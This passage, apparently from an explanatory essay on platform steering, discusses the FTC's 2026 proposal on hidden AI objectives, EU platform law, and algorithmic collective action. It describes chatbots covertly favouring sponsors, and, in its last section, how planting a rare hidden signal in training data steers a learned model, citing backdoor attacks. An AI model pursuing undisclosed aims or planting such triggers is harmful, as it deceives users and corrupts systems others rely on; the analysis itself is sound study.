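Even a perfect experiment on a ranking would not reveal why the operator chose that ranking. Franck and Peitz call this the inferential gap between a platform's design levers and its objectives, and discuss it in terms of counterfactuals, incentives and effects.

The two pairs of headphones described earlier show how these kinds of evidence could fit together. Suppose a shop lists the $80 pair above the $50 pair and earns a 10% commission on each, or $8 and $5. It has an incentive to steer buyers, but it may also believe that the more expensive pair suits most of them. If buyers return that pair more often than the cheaper one, that is evidence against this explanation, though the shop may have misjudged what suits them. If the commission on the cheaper pair then rises to 20%, or $10, and the shop moves that pair to the top although its price and reviews haven't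 changed, the shop would find it hard to explain the move as advice.

The accuracy of recommendations is a poor substitute for such evidence. *Recommender systems and competitive harm* (Pires et al., 2025) cites one study in which more precise recommendations were not always beneficial, and another in which some personalisation left everyone better off than a list of best-sellers. So a regulator can't assume that a shop is steering its customers just because it personalises heavily, or serving them just because it predicts well.

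Internal documents can narrow the gap further, as naviHealth's targets for its case managers did. But outsiders usually get such documents only through a leak or a lawsuit, often years after the decision. Franck and Peitz add that ranking is a continuous series of design choices, which makes it hard to police after the fact. A regulator may need a rule that works even when the operator's aim is uncertain.

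### The FTC's proposal on hidden objectives

One such rule would require operators to state their aims. In July 2026 the US government proposed something close to this for AI systems, in the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, sets out the reasoning:

1. AI companies tell customers, directly or through their marketing, that their systems try to give accurate, objective and useful answers.
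2. Customers therefore reasonably expect the systems to pursue those aims.
3. A company that deliberately designs its system to pursue a different aim, without telling them, may be deceiving them.
4. Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, already forbids this.

The company's motive doesn't matter. Mistakes caused by the technology's limits generally don't count, and a company can protect itself by prominently disclosing its aims.

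Read neutrally, the proposal would cover several of the cases described earlier, including a travel chatbot that secretly favoured sponsored flights and a chatbot with hidden instructions to ignore sources critical of its owner. But the FTC's examples are mostly about politics. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* lists adjusting facts to fit an ideology, building in "equity" goals, and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users.

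The proposal's emphasis reflects its origin in Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the result is a fairly aggressive theory of AI regulation, even though the administration wants less regulation of AI.

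The FTC's main target among the states is Colorado. The state had already repealed its original rules against "algorithmic discrimination", according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). But under a revised law enacted in May 2026, AI companies can be liable when customers use their products in ways that lead to discriminatory outcomes (Consumer Finance Monitor, *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy*, 2026). The FTC thinks companies may distort their systems' answers to avoid that liability. It holds that obeying state law is no defence against a charge of deception, and that federal law overrides conflicting state laws.

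Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, disputes the claim of conflict and argues that a company can obey both laws. It can change its system to satisfy Colorado and tell customers that it has done so, since by the FTC's own reasoning adequate disclosure prevents deception.

The FTC also assumes that making a system less discriminatory makes it less accurate. NCLC, a group that represents low-income consumers, disputes this in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. The Oakland drug forecasts support its view, since correcting them for where police had made arrests would have brought them closer to the health survey's estimates of drug use. The two goals can still conflict. If one group of borrowers defaults more often than another, a lender that predicts the same default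 rate for both will be less accurate, at least until lower interest rates change who defaults.

### Could the regulator steer too?

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign for digital rights, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They accept that accuracy has a clear meaning for software that diagnoses disease from labelled scans. They argue that a chatbot's individual statements can be right or wrong, but that the system as a whole has no neutral version against which to measure distortion. Before a chatbot is useful, its developers have to decide what to train it on, which answers to reward and how it should behave.

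They compare the proposal to a government agency telling newspapers that their readers expect the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer. They also warn that a future FTC could use the same power against a chatbot's answers on vaccine safety, climate science or American history.

Sayyed is more sympathetic to the FTC's purpose and agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if it serves other aims, but he finds the evidence weak. Slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" are ordinary sales talk. The FTC cites a figure that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. This shows that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about the system's training. The proposal's claim that companies secretly train models to distort facts is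 based on a single news story about one employee's remarks.

He also objects that the proposed rule is lopsided because it treats a hidden commitment to equity as suspect but exempts some refusals on safety grounds, when both can keep users from getting what they asked for. He would limit the FTC to things it can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it was supposed to.

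That limit would answer much of the three groups' objection. To show that a travel chatbot had secret instructions to favour three airlines, an investigator needs the instructions and the company's public description of the service. She doesn't need to decide which flight is best, let alone which account of American history is true. The proposal as drafted goes much further. It began with a president's order and singles out one side's ideas, so there is good reason to fear that the government would steer chatbots itself.

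The proposal also has limited legal force. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can issue. The public comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and at the end of August the official record still listed the statement as proposed.

### What European law reaches

The EU's Digital Markets Act bans certain practices by the largest platforms ("gatekeepers"), mostly regardless of motive. In the self-preferencing case that led to Google's fine in July 2026, the European Commission had to compare how Google displayed its own services and its rivals', but it didn't have to prove what Google's engineers intended. The RealPage settlement works in a similar way, by restricting the data the software can use.

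Franck and Peitz conclude that the act constrains the design of recommendations without regulating recommendation power as such. Its coverage of the aims they list is uneven:

| Platform's aim | What the Digital Markets Act does |
|---|---|
| Sell its own products | Bans ranking them more favourably than similar products from other firms |
| Keep sellers and users from leaving | Bans stopping sellers from offering better terms elsewhere, and makes it easier to change defaults and switch services |
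| Learn users' preferences | Requires consent before the platform combines personal data from different services |
| Earn commission from other firms' sales | Requires fair and non-discriminatory ranking conditions, but doesn't ban commissions |
| Keep people watching | No direct limit |
| Promote a political cause | No direct limit |

A gatekeeper that recommends the more expensive of two outside sellers' headphones therefore faces less legal risk than one that recommends its own, even if the buyer loses the same $20. The act protects competition, and customers benefit only where their interests match those of the platform's rivals.

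The act also forbids gatekeepers from using design to get around its rules. For example, a phone maker that has to let people choose another browser can't hide the choice behind misleading warnings. This gives officials some discretion, and ICLE, an American research centre, complains that the European Commission uses vague standards to judge whether interfaces are sufficiently "neutral". The worry resembles the one about the FTC, though a dispute over the layout of a browser menu leaves much less room for political bias than one over the accuracy of a chatbot's answers.

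A second EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers feeds more directly. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommendation system that works without profiling, which is the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a user's interests. All but the smallest platforms must also explain the main factors behind their recommendations.

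A feed without profiling prevents a platform from tailoring its steering to each user, but not from steering everyone in the same direction. The platform could still rank posts by popularity, or multiply one person's scores by 1,000, as Twitter's engineers reportedly did for Musk. Such a feed is not always healthier, either. Facebook's chronological feed showed users more untrustworthy content than its algorithmic feed did. A choice of feed may also help new users more than people who have used the algorithm for years, if those people keep following the accounts it has shown them.

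Another benefit of the choice is that researchers can compare two feeds on every large platform, as they already could on X. The Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request internal data from these platforms to study risks to society, such as effects on elections. If the platforms log their predictions, such requests could yield the records that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call essential.

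### Users who plant a signal

People can also resist steering without a regulator by coordinating the data they give a platform. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies how large a group needs to be to succeed.

Imagine a video site that learns to recognise educational videos from the tags that creators choose, and then promotes them. A group of creators adds the same faint watermark to all their videos and tags them "educational". If the plan works, the software will learn that the watermark means "educational" and will promote any later video that carries it. The chance of success, *S*, is at least

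*S*(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ

where α is the group's share of the data and ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. If 1% of creators take part and the watermark's pattern appears in 0.1% of ordinary videos, the result is 1 − 99 × 0.001, or 90.1%.

In a set of a million videos, for example, the group supplies 10,000, all with the watermark and the tag. Of the other 990,000, about 990 happen to contain the same pattern. Even if none of those 990 has the group's tag, they can outweigh at most 990 of the group's 10,000 videos, or 9.9%. For the rest, the software will learn the group's tag.

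The signal has to be rare, because if it appeared in 1% of ordinary videos, the same group would be guaranteed a success rate of only 1%. The simple version of the theorem also assumes that the platform learns the best possible rule from its data and that members can choose their own tags. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that weaker forms of the result hold without these assumptions.

They also calculate what the group could earn. If promotion adds β to a video's revenue and the watermark doesn't put viewers off, the average gain is at least *S* × β, where *S* is the success rate. With a success rate of 90.1% and promotion worth $100 a month, each video would earn on average at least $90.10 more a month. The group relies on the platform's own influence, so it would gain little if promotion hardly affected what people watched.

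Later work adds conditions to this result. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) shows that planting a signal is harder when data from people outside the collective strongly link that signal to another label. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds that when several groups act at once, their success depends on their sizes and on how well their aims agree.

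The evidence from practice is limited. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that experiments with language models on freelancers' CVs matched the theory, with success rising quickly as more workers took part. The experiments tested only whether a model would learn the signal, so they don't show whether anyone would get more work on a live platform. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also mention research on rearranging playlists to help lesser-known musicians and on raising prices on ride-hailing platforms.

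*Sync or Sink* (2025) cites a 2021 newspaper report that Taylor Swift fans shared tips for making her old *Fearless* album disappear when she released a new recording of it. Without a comparison, nobody can say how much the tips contributed to the new version's success.

The theorem is just as useful to people with worse motives. Its guarantee depends on the number of records, not on how many people supply them, so one company with 10,000 fake videos has the same guarantee as 10,000 creators with one video each. A gambling firm could use the watermark to pass off its advertisements as educational, and a political campaign could use one to spread propaganda. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner support the claim that hidden signals are easy to find by citing research on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a secret trigger in a model's training data.

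Platforms have good reason to look for such triggers and remove them. But a filter that catches the gambling firm's watermark would probably catch the creators' watermark too, and the platform would decide which to let through.
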